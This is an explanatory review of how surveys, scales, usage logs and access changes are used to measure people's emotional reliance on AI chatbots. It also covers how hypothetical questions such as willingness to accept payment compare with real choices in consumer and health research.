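# Survey answers and usage logs as evidence of emotional reliance on AI

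## What emotional reliance is and what can count as evidence of it

Emotional reliance on AI means depending on an AI system for comfort, companionship or help managing feelings, to the point where the system would be distressing to lose or hard to replace. These systems are mostly chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. Companies market some of them, such as Replika and Character.AI, as companions. Others, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose assistants that people also use to talk through an argument or a bad night.

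Emotional use of chatbots is common. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites surveys in which roughly one in five US adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, and more than a quarter of adults had used one as a personal therapist. These figures measure use, which may be a single request for advice. Reliance is harder to measure because it is defined by what happens when a person loses access, which most users have not experienced. So researchers study what people predict they would feel, what they remember doing, what they report during the day, what platforms record, and what happens in the few cases where access does change.

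### Heavy use, practical dependence, liking and addiction

Amount of use is a poor guide to emotional reliance. A programmer may consult a chatbot forty times a day and not mind switching to a competitor's, while someone who opens one only after phone calls with an estranged father may rely on it a good deal. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) likewise notes that similar amounts of use among older people can go with casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotion.

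Practical dependence, needing a system to get things done, is harder to distinguish from emotional reliance because it also causes distress when the system is unavailable. An outage will upset a student who needs a chatbot to finish an essay due at midnight, regardless of how the student feels about it.

People can come to like a chatbot more without needing it more. A year after a five-week experiment in 2024, Suh and colleagues surveyed its participants again. In the original experiment, people who had daily social and emotional conversations with a chatbot reported more attachment to it, but their self-reported dependence did not measurably rise.

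Addiction is a much stronger claim than emotional reliance. Suh and colleagues study "problematic AI use", meaning engagement that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) reserves even the word "dependence" for cases with impaired control or functional harm. Emotional reliance requires neither. A widower who talks to a companion app every evening, sleeps well and sees his children on Sundays may rely on it emotionally without having a disorder.

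### Five components

Emotional reliance has five signs that someone could in principle observe: the person turns to AI when upset, prefers it to people, becomes distressed when it is unavailable, sees less of other people because of it, or tries to cut down and fails. A person can show some of these signs without the others. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a questionnaire study by Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), two participants turned to AI for help, but only one preferred it to people. That participant went to chatbots ahead of people they knew, while the other used AI "for support when no humans are available".

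The signs that best fit the definition of emotional reliance are turning to AI when upset and feeling distressed when it is unavailable. Lost human contact and failed attempts to cut down are signs that reliance has begun to do harm, but a person can rely heavily on AI without either. Some researchers already separate such outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial with 981 people that used distinct measures for loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

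### Five kinds of evidence

- With a hypothetical-choice question, researchers ask what a person would do or feel in a situation that will not follow from the answer, such as the chatbot vanishing tomorrow, or what payment would persuade them to give it up for a month (their willingness to accept). The answer costs the respondent nothing and rests on a forecast of their own feelings.
- For recalled use and questionnaire scales, respondents report what they did or felt over some past period, or rate their agreement with a set of statements. This is cheap and can reach users of any product, but everything passes through memory and self-image.
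- In experience sampling, participants answer short questionnaires repeatedly in daily life, about the present moment or the past few hours. Little time is left for forgetting, though a participant can ignore a prompt at exactly the moment that matters.
- Usage logs are records that a platform or device makes of when and how someone used a system, sometimes with the text of the conversations, which researchers can label for emotional content with a program called an affective classifier. Logs do not depend on memory, and they contain almost nothing about the rest of the person's life.
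- Changes in access include outages, product updates and deactivation experiments, in which researchers randomly assign some existing users to give up a service for a period. They come nearest to the loss in the definition, but somebody still has to measure how the users respond.

In the table, "directly" means the method captures the event itself or a report the person makes within hours of it. "Indirectly" means someone has to infer the event from a forecast, a memory or a trace.

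| Component | Hypothetical choice | Recall and scales | Experience sampling | Usage logs | Changes in access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning to AI when upset | Indirectly (forecast) | Indirectly (memory) | Directly | Indirectly, and only with conversation text | Indirectly (what people do instead) |
| Preferring AI to people | Indirectly (stated preference) | Indirectly (memory) | Directly, if prompts cover who else was available | Not at all | Indirectly (whether people fill the gap) |
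| Distress when AI is unavailable | Indirectly (forecast) | Indirectly (memory of past interruptions) | Directly, if an interruption falls within the study | Indirectly (messages after access returns) | Directly, if someone measures mood at the time |
| Displacement of human contact | Not at all | Indirectly (memory) | Indirectly (contact and AI use may move together) | Not at all | Directly, if someone measures contact with and without access |
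| Failed attempts to cut down | Not at all | Indirectly (memory) | Directly, if prompts cover intentions | Indirectly (use drops, then returns) | Indirectly (the attempt is the researcher's idea) |

Displacement is the row that needs the strongest evidence, because it is a causal claim that the person would have seen more of other people without the chatbot. A correlation cannot establish this, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which regular users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks felt less lonely and socialised more in person, although most of them used AI mainly for everyday work. So AI may displace company even among people who do not rely on it for comfort.

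Distress is difficult to study because the events that reveal it are mostly unplanned. After Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on a Reddit forum reacted with grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares those reactions to withdrawal but acknowledges that they may not be clinically diagnosable. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports grief among some users whose AI companions had received a personality update. People who write on a forum about a lost companion are the ones who minded losing it, so their posts show that such distress exists but not how common it is.

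### How dependence scales work

A dependence scale is a list of statements. Respondents mark how much they agree with each, and the researcher adds or averages the answers. One statement in current use is "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". Another is that they "would not be able to bear it" if they lost access. Respondents can answer the first from memory but have to imagine the situation in the second, so a single score can mix two kinds of evidence.

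Many of these scales are based on questionnaires about internet, smartphone and gaming addiction. Their items cover preoccupation, discomfort when the activity is unavailable, loss of control, neglect of other interests and use as an escape from low mood. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) warns that some scales built on addiction symptoms may confound emotional dependence with functional dependence. Someone who reports craving a chatbot could want company or help with a task.

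Other scales are based on attachment theory, the psychological theory of how people seek security from particular others. Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025) announced a scale that applies two dimensions of human relationships, attachment anxiety and avoidance, to AI. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that separates emotional closeness, the substitution of AI for human contact, and moral regard for the AI.

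Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, built a questionnaire from users' own accounts. They interviewed 52 people who had emotional ties to chatbots, marked 477 meaningful passages in the transcripts, and grouped these into 48 themes and then six dimensions, from which they wrote the items. They then gave the items to 673 Chinese users and applied factor analysis, a technique for finding which items people tend to answer alike. Twenty items remained in four groups, which covered emotional realism (the sense that the AI's care is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. The interviewees were all 35 or younger, and 35 of the 52 described the chatbot as a romantic partner. A romance factor might well not have appeared if the researchers had started by interviewing users of an office assistant.

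Two properties decide whether a scale is any good. Reliability is consistency: the same state of affairs should produce the same result. It applies to human judges too, and when two of Chen's coders independently recoded six transcripts, they agreed on average 76.5% of the time. For questionnaires the usual figure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as people answer the items more alike. In its standardised form, for k items whose answers correlate with one another at r on average,

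α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Suh and colleagues report an alpha of 0.87 for their ten-item measure of problematic use, which corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.4. With three items and the same average correlation, alpha would be only 0.67. A long questionnaire can thus look reliable even when its items are fairly weakly related.

A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Alpha can't establish this, because answers to ten questions about homework would also correlate with one another. Researchers test validity by checking whether scores correlate with other things the scale should predict. Scores on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, from which Suh and colleagues adapted theirs, correlate with depression and psychological distress, and the team takes this as a sign that the scale captures more than heavy use. This is modest support, because unhappy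 people may answer many kinds of questions more negatively.

Suh and colleagues left out two items from the original scale, one on anxiety when ChatGPT is unavailable and one on failed attempts to cut down, because another scale in the same survey already covered them. This was reasonable, but the resulting score doesn't measure two of the five components of emotional reliance. The team also found that using AI for emotional purposes explained more of the link between people's earlier motives and their later problematic use than frequency of use did. Part of that result is probably built into the measure, because one of the items they kept counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a symptom.

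Most of these claims rest on correlation, which shows how closely two measures rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such pattern. It doesn't show whether the levels agree. If everyone in a class overstates their height by ten centimetres, stated and true height still correlate perfectly.

### When young adults call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 US residents aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI. The typical member of this group used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest. Self-described dependence correlated with frequency of use at 0.53 and with growth in use over time at 0.35. Session length and time since first use did not distinguish the groups. The finding on session length raises doubts about laws in some US states that require a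 warning after three hours with a companion chatbot.

The null result for session length does not rule out a modest link. Milton and colleagues corrected for 80 separate correlations, then ignored any group difference smaller than 0.7 standard deviations. They also relied on participants' estimates of their own use.

Overall scores on every dependence scale fell on the "disagree" side, even among the 74. The median respondent in both groups gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether they were emotionally dependent on chatbots, yet answers to that item correlated with self-described dependence at 0.39. People's scale scores followed roughly the same order as their self-described dependence, but the scores were so low that a cut-off in the middle of the scale would have classed few people as dependent.

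Milton and colleagues conclude that existing scales fit young people's experience badly. A simpler explanation for much of the result is that these participants mostly meant practical dependence. They wrote about coursework, code and decisions, only five of the 74 reported companionship-related uses, and the median dependent participant "somewhat disagreed" with using chatbots to manage feelings. A valid scale of *emotional* dependence should give such people low scores. This explanation does not account for why they also tended to disagree with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots", though agreeing would have meant admitting that their reliance was excessive. A headline saying that a quarter of young users depend on AI would be accurate about how this sample described itself but badly wrong as an estimate of emotional reliance.

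### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Psychologists disagree about whether ties to chatbots ever amount to attachment or addiction in the technical sense. Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University led a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* which concludes that the evidence so far shows neither. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the reviewers compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with the classic definition of attachment. Under that definition, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it in distress, explore the world from it as a secure base, and suffer when separated from it. The studies documented a wide range of meaningful bonds but did not meet the standard for attachment or for a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers had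 lost their original search records and call their set non-exhaustive, so their conclusion covers only these 12 studies, and a better study may exist outside the set.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, treat chatbot addiction as real and sort it into escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* uses attachment to explain how chatbots create deep bonds. However, Neuroscience News, reporting on the Waseda attachment scale, cautioned that its results do not mean people are forming genuine attachments to AI. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (2026) also notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

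Emotional reliance is a weaker claim than attachment or addiction, and it can be true of a person however this dispute ends. The dispute has, however, clarified what tests a stronger claim would have to pass. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) sets out four questions for classing a tie as an attachment, an "affective social bond" or no relationship, with intermediate classes for incomplete evidence. Khan and Blagrove wrote the procedure for robots, but most of the reasoning also applies to chatbots. They start from the psychologist Mary Ainsworth's criteria for an affectional bond: it lasts, it concerns one particular figure, it matters emotionally, the person wants to stay close, and involuntary separation causes distress. Attachment also requires security, meaning that the figure provides comfort under threat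 and a base from which to explore. An affective social bond requires that the person choose this partner over an available alternative and that the partner measurably regulate the person's bodily state. Hours of use don't establish any of this, and neither does a study that offers a single chatbot and no alternative. Khan and Blagrove agree with earlier researchers that no current human–robot relationship qualifies as an attachment.

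Distress at interrupted contact is therefore necessary for a bond but not sufficient for attachment, and it can mislead even about bonds, as the student with the midnight deadline shows. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes, as a hypothesis and not an established syndrome, that trouble adapting to the loss of one particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress beyond what general dependence on AI would predict. This suggests a way to separate the cases. A researcher could interrupt access and offer a technically comparable assistant instead. The student would carry on with the essay, while someone attached to a particular companion would not be consoled. But a person who takes comfort from whichever chatbot is available would also accept the substitute, despite relying on AI emotionally.

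## Writing and reading questions about hypothetical choices

Cutting off someone's access to an AI companion is expensive and can be unkind, so most researchers ask people to imagine losing it. They ask whether a person would rather talk to an AI or to somebody else, which of two things they would give up, how much they would miss the AI, or how much money they would accept to go without it. All four kinds of question measure something close to emotional reliance, but small changes in wording can change the results a lot.

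### An AI or a person

In May 2026 Elon University surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots for social or emotional purposes. Using a chatbot for amusement was enough to qualify. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) asked respondents whether, in general, they would rather have a conversation with AI or with friends or family members. Eleven per cent chose AI, 59% chose friends or family, 27% said they valued both similarly, and 3% did not know.

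If Rainie and Husser had left out the "both similarly" option, the 27% who chose it would have had to choose one or the other, and the share choosing AI could have been anywhere from 11% to 38%.

Among respondents with little social contact, 23% preferred AI, compared with 4% of the most sociable. Isolated people may rely on AI more, or they may simply have no "friends or family members" nearby, or none they get on with. One respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which presents the same survey, liked having "someone" to chat with when bored and added that they had no friends. The question also doesn't specify a topic, so a person who would rather discuss baking with a chatbot than with a brother who finds it boring counts towards the 11%.

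Whether people say they would choose AI or a human may depend on which human the question offers. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people in three studies to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with a chatbot or with a stranger who was also taking part. Between 63% and 76% chose the chatbot. In a fourth study, where the human option was described as "a human", 25% said at the start that they would choose AI to talk about personal issues, and 82% said they would choose a human. Shi and colleagues suggest that people in the fourth study may have had a close friend or a therapist in mind. The samples and answer formats also differed, so the change in the human option may not explain the whole gap.

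The reasons for choosing the chatbot also suggest something other than reliance. People who chose it expected it to be much less judgmental than a stranger, but they rated the stranger as slightly more emotionally supportive. Many of them may just have been wary of confiding in someone they had never met.

### What a shift in preference adds

The fourth study was the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which participants talked to ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose AI for talking about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

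| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Change in points | Would choose a human, before → after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% → 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% → 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% → 81.6% | −1.5 |

These changes are in percentage points, so the personal group's rise of 11.6 points from 31.6% is a relative increase of about 37%. People could choose both options or neither, so a participant who came to see AI as a second place to take a problem would raise the AI figure without lowering the human one. After a month of personal conversations, far more people in that group would still choose a human than would choose AI.

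A difference in change between randomised groups is better evidence than any single percentage in the table. Some participants may choose AI because they want to seem up to date, which would inflate the starting figure. But randomisation should spread them fairly evenly across the groups, and they should have the same motive both times they answer, so they can't by themselves explain why only one group changed. Nor can odd wording, or news about AI that reached everyone during the month. Subtracting the change in the non-personal group from the change in the personal group leaves a shift of 12.8 points towards AI and 8.8 points away from humans, most likely caused by the assigned topic.

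Despite randomisation, the personal group was already 11 points more favourable to AI than the non-personal group before the conversations began. With roughly 330 people in each group, chance would seldom produce a gap that large. Fang and colleagues report that 2,539 people enrolled and only 981 finished, so uneven drop-out may have left the groups less alike than they were when assigned. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference for AI and still found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one. This adjustment can't remove unmeasured differences between the groups, such as how readily the people who stayed take to new habits.

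Even a clear shift in stated preference would not show that behaviour had changed. Participants had spent four weeks discussing their lives with ChatGPT because researchers asked them to. Some may have discovered that it was better at this than they had thought, and others may have guessed what the researchers expected. Either could change their answers without changing how often they talked to other people. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track whom people actually turned to. Emotional dependence did not follow the same pattern, either. Once Fang and colleagues took time spent into account, the personal group scored slightly lower on it than the open-ended group.

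Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, use the shift to argue that rules for companion apps should also cover general-purpose chatbots. The trial supports part of their case, since ordinary ChatGPT changed people's answers without any companion features. Testing their larger worry, that people will invest less in human relationships, requires evidence about those relationships.

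### Which of two things to give up

Asking people which of two things they would give up ranks the two but doesn't show how much they care about either. Tom's Guide's *People would give up social media before ChatGPT, a new survey finds* describes a poll of more than 1,200 Gen Z adults by AI Resume Builder, a vendor of AI software. Nearly one in four said they would rather give up social media than lose ChatGPT or similar tools, so the headline is true of only a minority of the sample.

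People in that quarter could have had many reasons for their answer. Someone who has already deleted TikTok twice might be glad to lose it, and a student with exams in three weeks would have good reason to keep a free tutor. Respondents in this poll described AI tools as useful and efficient, which suggests practical dependence. A person who cared little about either service would still have to name one if the poll offered only two answers. The article doesn't reproduce the question or its options, so readers can't tell whether "neither" was available.

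Respondents may also answer in ways that make them look good. Nine in ten said they could not imagine life without conversational AI, yet only 40% used ChatGPT daily. Some of the nine in ten were probably expressing enthusiasm or a wish to sound modern. Other people may understate their reliance. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, cite research on people underreporting their use of AI because of how it looks. Someone embarrassed to have used a chatbot for a cover letter is unlikely to want to tell a pollster that they would miss its company. The pressures to overstate and understate may differ by age group and kind of use, so no single correction can deal with them.

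A hypothetical choice is more informative when both options serve the same need. For example, a survey could ask people to choose between a chatbot and a weekly call with a friend, since both can provide company.

### How much people would miss it

Rainie and Husser also asked respondents how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Twenty-four per cent said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Of the heaviest users, 44% said they would miss it a lot, compared with 6% of the lightest.

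This form of the question comes closer to emotional reliance than the others because it mentions both a loss and a personal purpose. It also includes people that a preference question leaves out. Only 11% of the same sample would rather talk to AI than to friends or family, so even if all of them would also miss AI a lot, at least 13% of the sample would miss it a lot without preferring it.

The 36% who would not miss such talks are harder to interpret, because many of them may rarely have had any. When asked about their habits, 38% of the sample disagreed that they used AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. To measure how common reliance is among people who confide in AI, a researcher would have to exclude everyone else, which would probably raise the share who would miss it a lot.

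Another item in the same survey of 1,000 people produced a higher figure, which a headline could equally use. Thirty-eight per cent agreed that they would feel "a personal loss" if they could no longer interact with AI. More people may have agreed, even though this sounds stronger than missing something, because the item covers every kind of interaction, including help with work, and because people tend to agree with statements that researchers put to them. The two questions differ in subject, answer format and strength of language, so the 14-point gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

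Novelty may also explain some of the answers. About a third of the respondents had been using AI for less than a year, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center acknowledges that some may be "fooling around" with it. Missing AI also doesn't imply attachment to a particular system. One respondent would drop their current tool for a better one "with zero emotional response", but might still miss AI badly if every chatbot disappeared.

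### Predicting one's own feelings

People asked how much they would miss something have to predict their own feelings, a task psychologists call affective forecasting. People usually predict correctly whether an event will feel good or bad, but they are less accurate about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

The best-known error is impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. One common cause is focalism, where a person who imagines losing a chatbot thinks about the empty evening and forgets the television, chores and visitors that would help fill it. Another is immune neglect, where people underestimate how quickly they will adapt to a loss or find reasons not to mind it. Both errors would make the 24% an overestimate of how many people would actually suffer.

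A third error can have the opposite effect. People who are calm tend to underestimate what they will want when agitated. Someone who fills in a survey over lunch may not remember how much the chatbot mattered after an argument with their partner. So impact bias gives some reason to expect exaggeration on average, but it doesn't show that any particular respondent has exaggerated.

Direct evidence about forecasts of AI support is scarce, but Shi and colleagues collected some in two of their experiments. Participants rated how supportive and how judgmental a chatbot and a human stranger would be, then had a five-minute text conversation with one of them and rated that partner again. Those who talked to the chatbot found it more supportive than they had expected, by 1.07 points, while those who talked to a person felt less judged than they had expected, by 1.23 points. People who had asked for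 a human and got one received less support than they had expected.

These forecasts were wrong about an event only minutes away. But they were about meeting a partner, while a question about missing AI is about losing one. A regular user knows far more than these participants did about what a chatbot provides, but may never have gone a month without it. The user's answer is best read as a report of how much they value the chatbot now.

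### The payment people would take

Economists put a dollar value on losing something by estimating the smallest payment people would accept to give it up, known as willingness to accept. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, estimated this for generative AI among US adults who already used it. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. The survey offered each person one payment, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, for giving up AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for one month, starting the next morning. The person could only accept or refuse.

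A woman who refuses $50 to give up AI for a month wants more than $50, but she might want $51 or $5,000. The method works because researchers assign the prices at random. The people offered $50 therefore resemble the people offered $200, and the share who refuse each price estimates the share of all users who value a month of AI above that price. Plotting these shares against the prices gives a demand curve.

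*Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* (Collis) reports a survey with slightly different prices and gives the share of people who would keep AI at each one. The last column below shows how much each price range adds to the mean, assuming that everyone would keep AI if offered nothing and that the share falls in a straight line between prices.

| Payment for one month without AI | Share who would keep AI | Added to the mean since the previous price |
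|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

The mean is the area under the curve, because each extra dollar counts once for every person who would demand it. For example, about 20% of users on average would still refuse between $150 and $400, so that range adds about 20% of $250, or $50. The column adds up to $98, the mean that Collis reports, and about half of it comes from this last range. The median, the price at which half of users would accept, is a little over $3. Forty-four per cent would give up AI for a month for $1.

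For their own surveys, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the answers. They modelled the probability that a person accepts a payment of p dollars as

P(p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)),

where α and β are numbers estimated from the data. The probability reaches one half when α + β ln p equals zero, so the median is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under 1 − P(p) from $0 to $500. The calculation has to stop somewhere, and 12% of respondents refused even $500, so anything they wanted above that is missing from the mean.

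Between July 2025 and March 2026, the mean rose from $98 to $124.50 and the median from $3.40 to $11.40. The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places, but the rise is large either way. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that the value per user then fell slightly between March and July 2026, while the estimated national total rose because more people were using AI. The national total can therefore rise even when the average user values AI a little less.

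A single high answer can raise the mean without changing the median. If five hypothetical users would give up AI for $2, $4, $10, $34 and $450, their mean price is $100 and their median is $10. If the last person's price rises to $950, the mean doubles to $200 and the median stays at $10. With answers capped at $500, as in the Stanford calculation, the mean would rise only to $110. The median is the better guide to how the typical user feels. But emotional reliance may well be concentrated in a minority, which the median can't show. To study that minority, a researcher needs the upper end of the curve and some information about the people in it.

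Nothing in the paper indicates that anyone received the money or went without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list hypothetical bias among their limitations and leave checks against revealed preferences to future work. Collis explains that researchers can run this kind of experiment with real consequences, and that doing so for Facebook produced valuations 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. Collis does not say that the AI survey was run that way. Respondents can accept $1 in a hypothetical survey without having to go without ChatGPT the next morning. If they refuse $500, they may want more money, or they may dislike the idea of being paid to stop.

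Even if real money were at stake, the price someone asks to give up a chatbot would not show whether their reliance on it is emotional. Two people might both ask for $100, which puts them at the same point on the demand curve. One is a bookkeeper who uses the chatbot to reconcile invoices and would otherwise lose an evening a week. The other moved to a new city after a divorce and talks to the chatbot most nights before bed. If both were offered a good accounting program as a replacement, the bookkeeper's price might fall to almost nothing, while the other person's would not change.

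The Stanford data suggest that the bookkeeper is the more typical case. Frequency of use was the best predictor of how much people valued AI, with regular users' median valuation about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users. People who used AI at work, for technical help or to find information also tended to value it more. About a fifth of respondents used it for "self-expression", a category that covered chitchat, relationships and reflection but also games and role play. They were about four percentage points less likely to accept an offer than otherwise similar users, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. Because the category is so mixed, it could easily hide a small group with strong emotional ties to AI.

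### Wording a better question

A hypothetical-choice question should state how long the loss would last and when it would start. Most people can put up with a weekend without AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that people may want more than twelve times as much money to give it up for a year as for a month. Starting the loss "tomorrow morning" makes it vivid, but a deadline on Friday can then lead someone to ask for more money.

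The question also has to specify what remains available. "A human" could be a stranger or a spouse, and the results from Shi and colleagues suggest how much that can matter. If the question is about losing an AI, respondents need to know whether they would lose one product or all of them, since some would be content with a replacement. The Stanford team say their offer covered "all AI tools", but the questionnaire printed with the paper has "any AI tool", which a literal reader could take to mean just one.

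Naming the purpose in the question distinguishes a bookkeeper who uses AI for work from someone who talks to it before bed. Researchers can ask people to imagine losing AI for personal conversations while keeping it for work, or ask for a separate price for each use. People who never use AI for personal conversations should be able to say so, so that they aren't counted with people who do but wouldn't miss it.

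Finally, respondents need options such as "neither", "both equally" or "I don't know", depending on the question. A question about whether people would miss AI could also offer "I would be relieved", which someone trying to cut down might well choose. The Elon survey did not offer it. A researcher who can't decide between two wordings can give each to a random half of the sample. If the two versions differ in only one respect, comparing the answers will show how much that difference matters.

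A question that follows these rules is longer than most pollsters would like:

*Suppose that for the next two weeks you could not use any AI chatbot to talk about personal worries, but could still use one for work or study. If something upset you during that time, what would you most likely do?*

- Talk to a friend, partner or family member
- Talk to a counsellor or another professional
- Deal with it on my own
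- Something else
- Nothing would change, because I don't talk to AI about personal worries
- I don't know

Researchers could then ask how well that alternative would work. Someone who would deal with the problem alone, and badly, is closer to emotional reliance than someone who would call a friend and feel just as well afterwards, because the friend is an easy substitute.

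## How far stated choices differ from real ones in consumer and health research

Economists and health researchers have often compared what people say they would choose with what they actually choose. Most of these studies concern shopping, donations or medical care, and none measures emotional reliance on AI. But they show how large the gap can be, and that it isn't always in the direction people expect.

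### Measuring the gap with real money

Hypothetical bias is the systematic difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. To measure it, researchers usually offer the same thing to two similar groups and make only one of them pay. People in one group might say what they would pay for a jar of honey, while those in the other name a price knowing they will have to pay. If the averages are $12 and $8, the ratio of stated to real value is 1.5.

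Researchers can also put both questions to the same people. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* favours this design because it makes a gap between the answers less likely to come from differences between groups. But someone who has just said they would pay $12 may feel obliged to pay it. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found smaller gaps in studies that used the same people twice, and suggest that participants may have been trying to stay consistent.

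Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have compared what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) gave rise to the common belief that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about three. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) drew on many more studies. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) covered several sectors, including health, and *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covered only goods people buy for themselves.

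| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Stated value ÷ real value |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | About 3 on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | Almost 2 on average |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers, 159 comparisons | Simple average 3.2; 1.79 when weighted by precision |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies | About 1.2 on average |

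Much of the disagreement comes from a few extreme results. The ratios that Murphy and colleagues collected ran from 0.76, where people paid more than they had said they would, to 25.08. The ten highest averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Half of the ratios lay between 0.85 and 1.50, so the gap in a typical study is modest. Murphy and colleagues looked for a pattern in the extreme results but found none.

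The gap also grows with the sum people state. In the model that Murphy and colleagues fitted to their data, people who say they would pay $10 pay about $10, while people who say $32.50 pay about half that. Questions that ask people to choose between options produced smaller gaps than questions that ask them to name a price. Studies with students produced larger gaps, but all were laboratory experiments, so the team could not tell whether the students or the setting caused the difference. Penn and Hu later found students no less reliable than other people.

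Some of the measured gap may not be hypothetical bias. Kanya and colleagues found that the hypothetical and real surveys often differed in other ways, such as how researchers recruited people or asked the question. But the "real" choices usually took place in an experiment, where participants may have known that someone was watching. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) quotes Wuyang Hu, who takes those observations "with a grain of salt" and thinks the true gap may be larger.

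### Payments for giving something up

All these ratios concern what people would pay to get something, whereas the AI valuations in the previous section concern what people would accept to go without something they already have. List and Gallet concluded that hypothetical bias was larger for the second kind of question. When Murphy and colleagues rechecked the data, they found only eight such observations, and the difference depended on two extreme values from a single study. That study also used different methods to get the hypothetical and real prices.

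Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, gathered 86 comparisons from 21 studies. Most showed either no hypothetical bias or less than is usual for purchases. They also ran a field experiment in which people named the payment they would accept for a container of honey, some hypothetically and some for real. The two sets of prices did not differ significantly.

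Going without an online service for a month takes longer than parting with honey, and might be tedious. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered some participants money to give up digital services and paid them only if they did. The median user wanted about $48 to go without Facebook for a month. An earlier version of the paper (2018) reports that the team's choice experiments showed "convergent validity" with established methods, including experiments with real payments. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same thing give results that agree, but two methods can agree about who values Facebook most and still disagree about the dollar amounts. Collis puts the real valuations of Facebook at 3.5 times the hypothetical ones (see the previous section).

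So the gap was reversed for Facebook, with people understating what the service was worth to them. People may say yes too easily when the answer has no consequences, whether they are asked to buy something or to accept money for giving it up. Casually agreeing to buy a juicer for $40 makes the juicer look more valuable than it is, while casually agreeing to leave Facebook for $10 makes Facebook look less valuable. If so, hypothetical surveys about giving up AI would also produce valuations that are too low. The honey result suggests that this does not happen with everything people give up.

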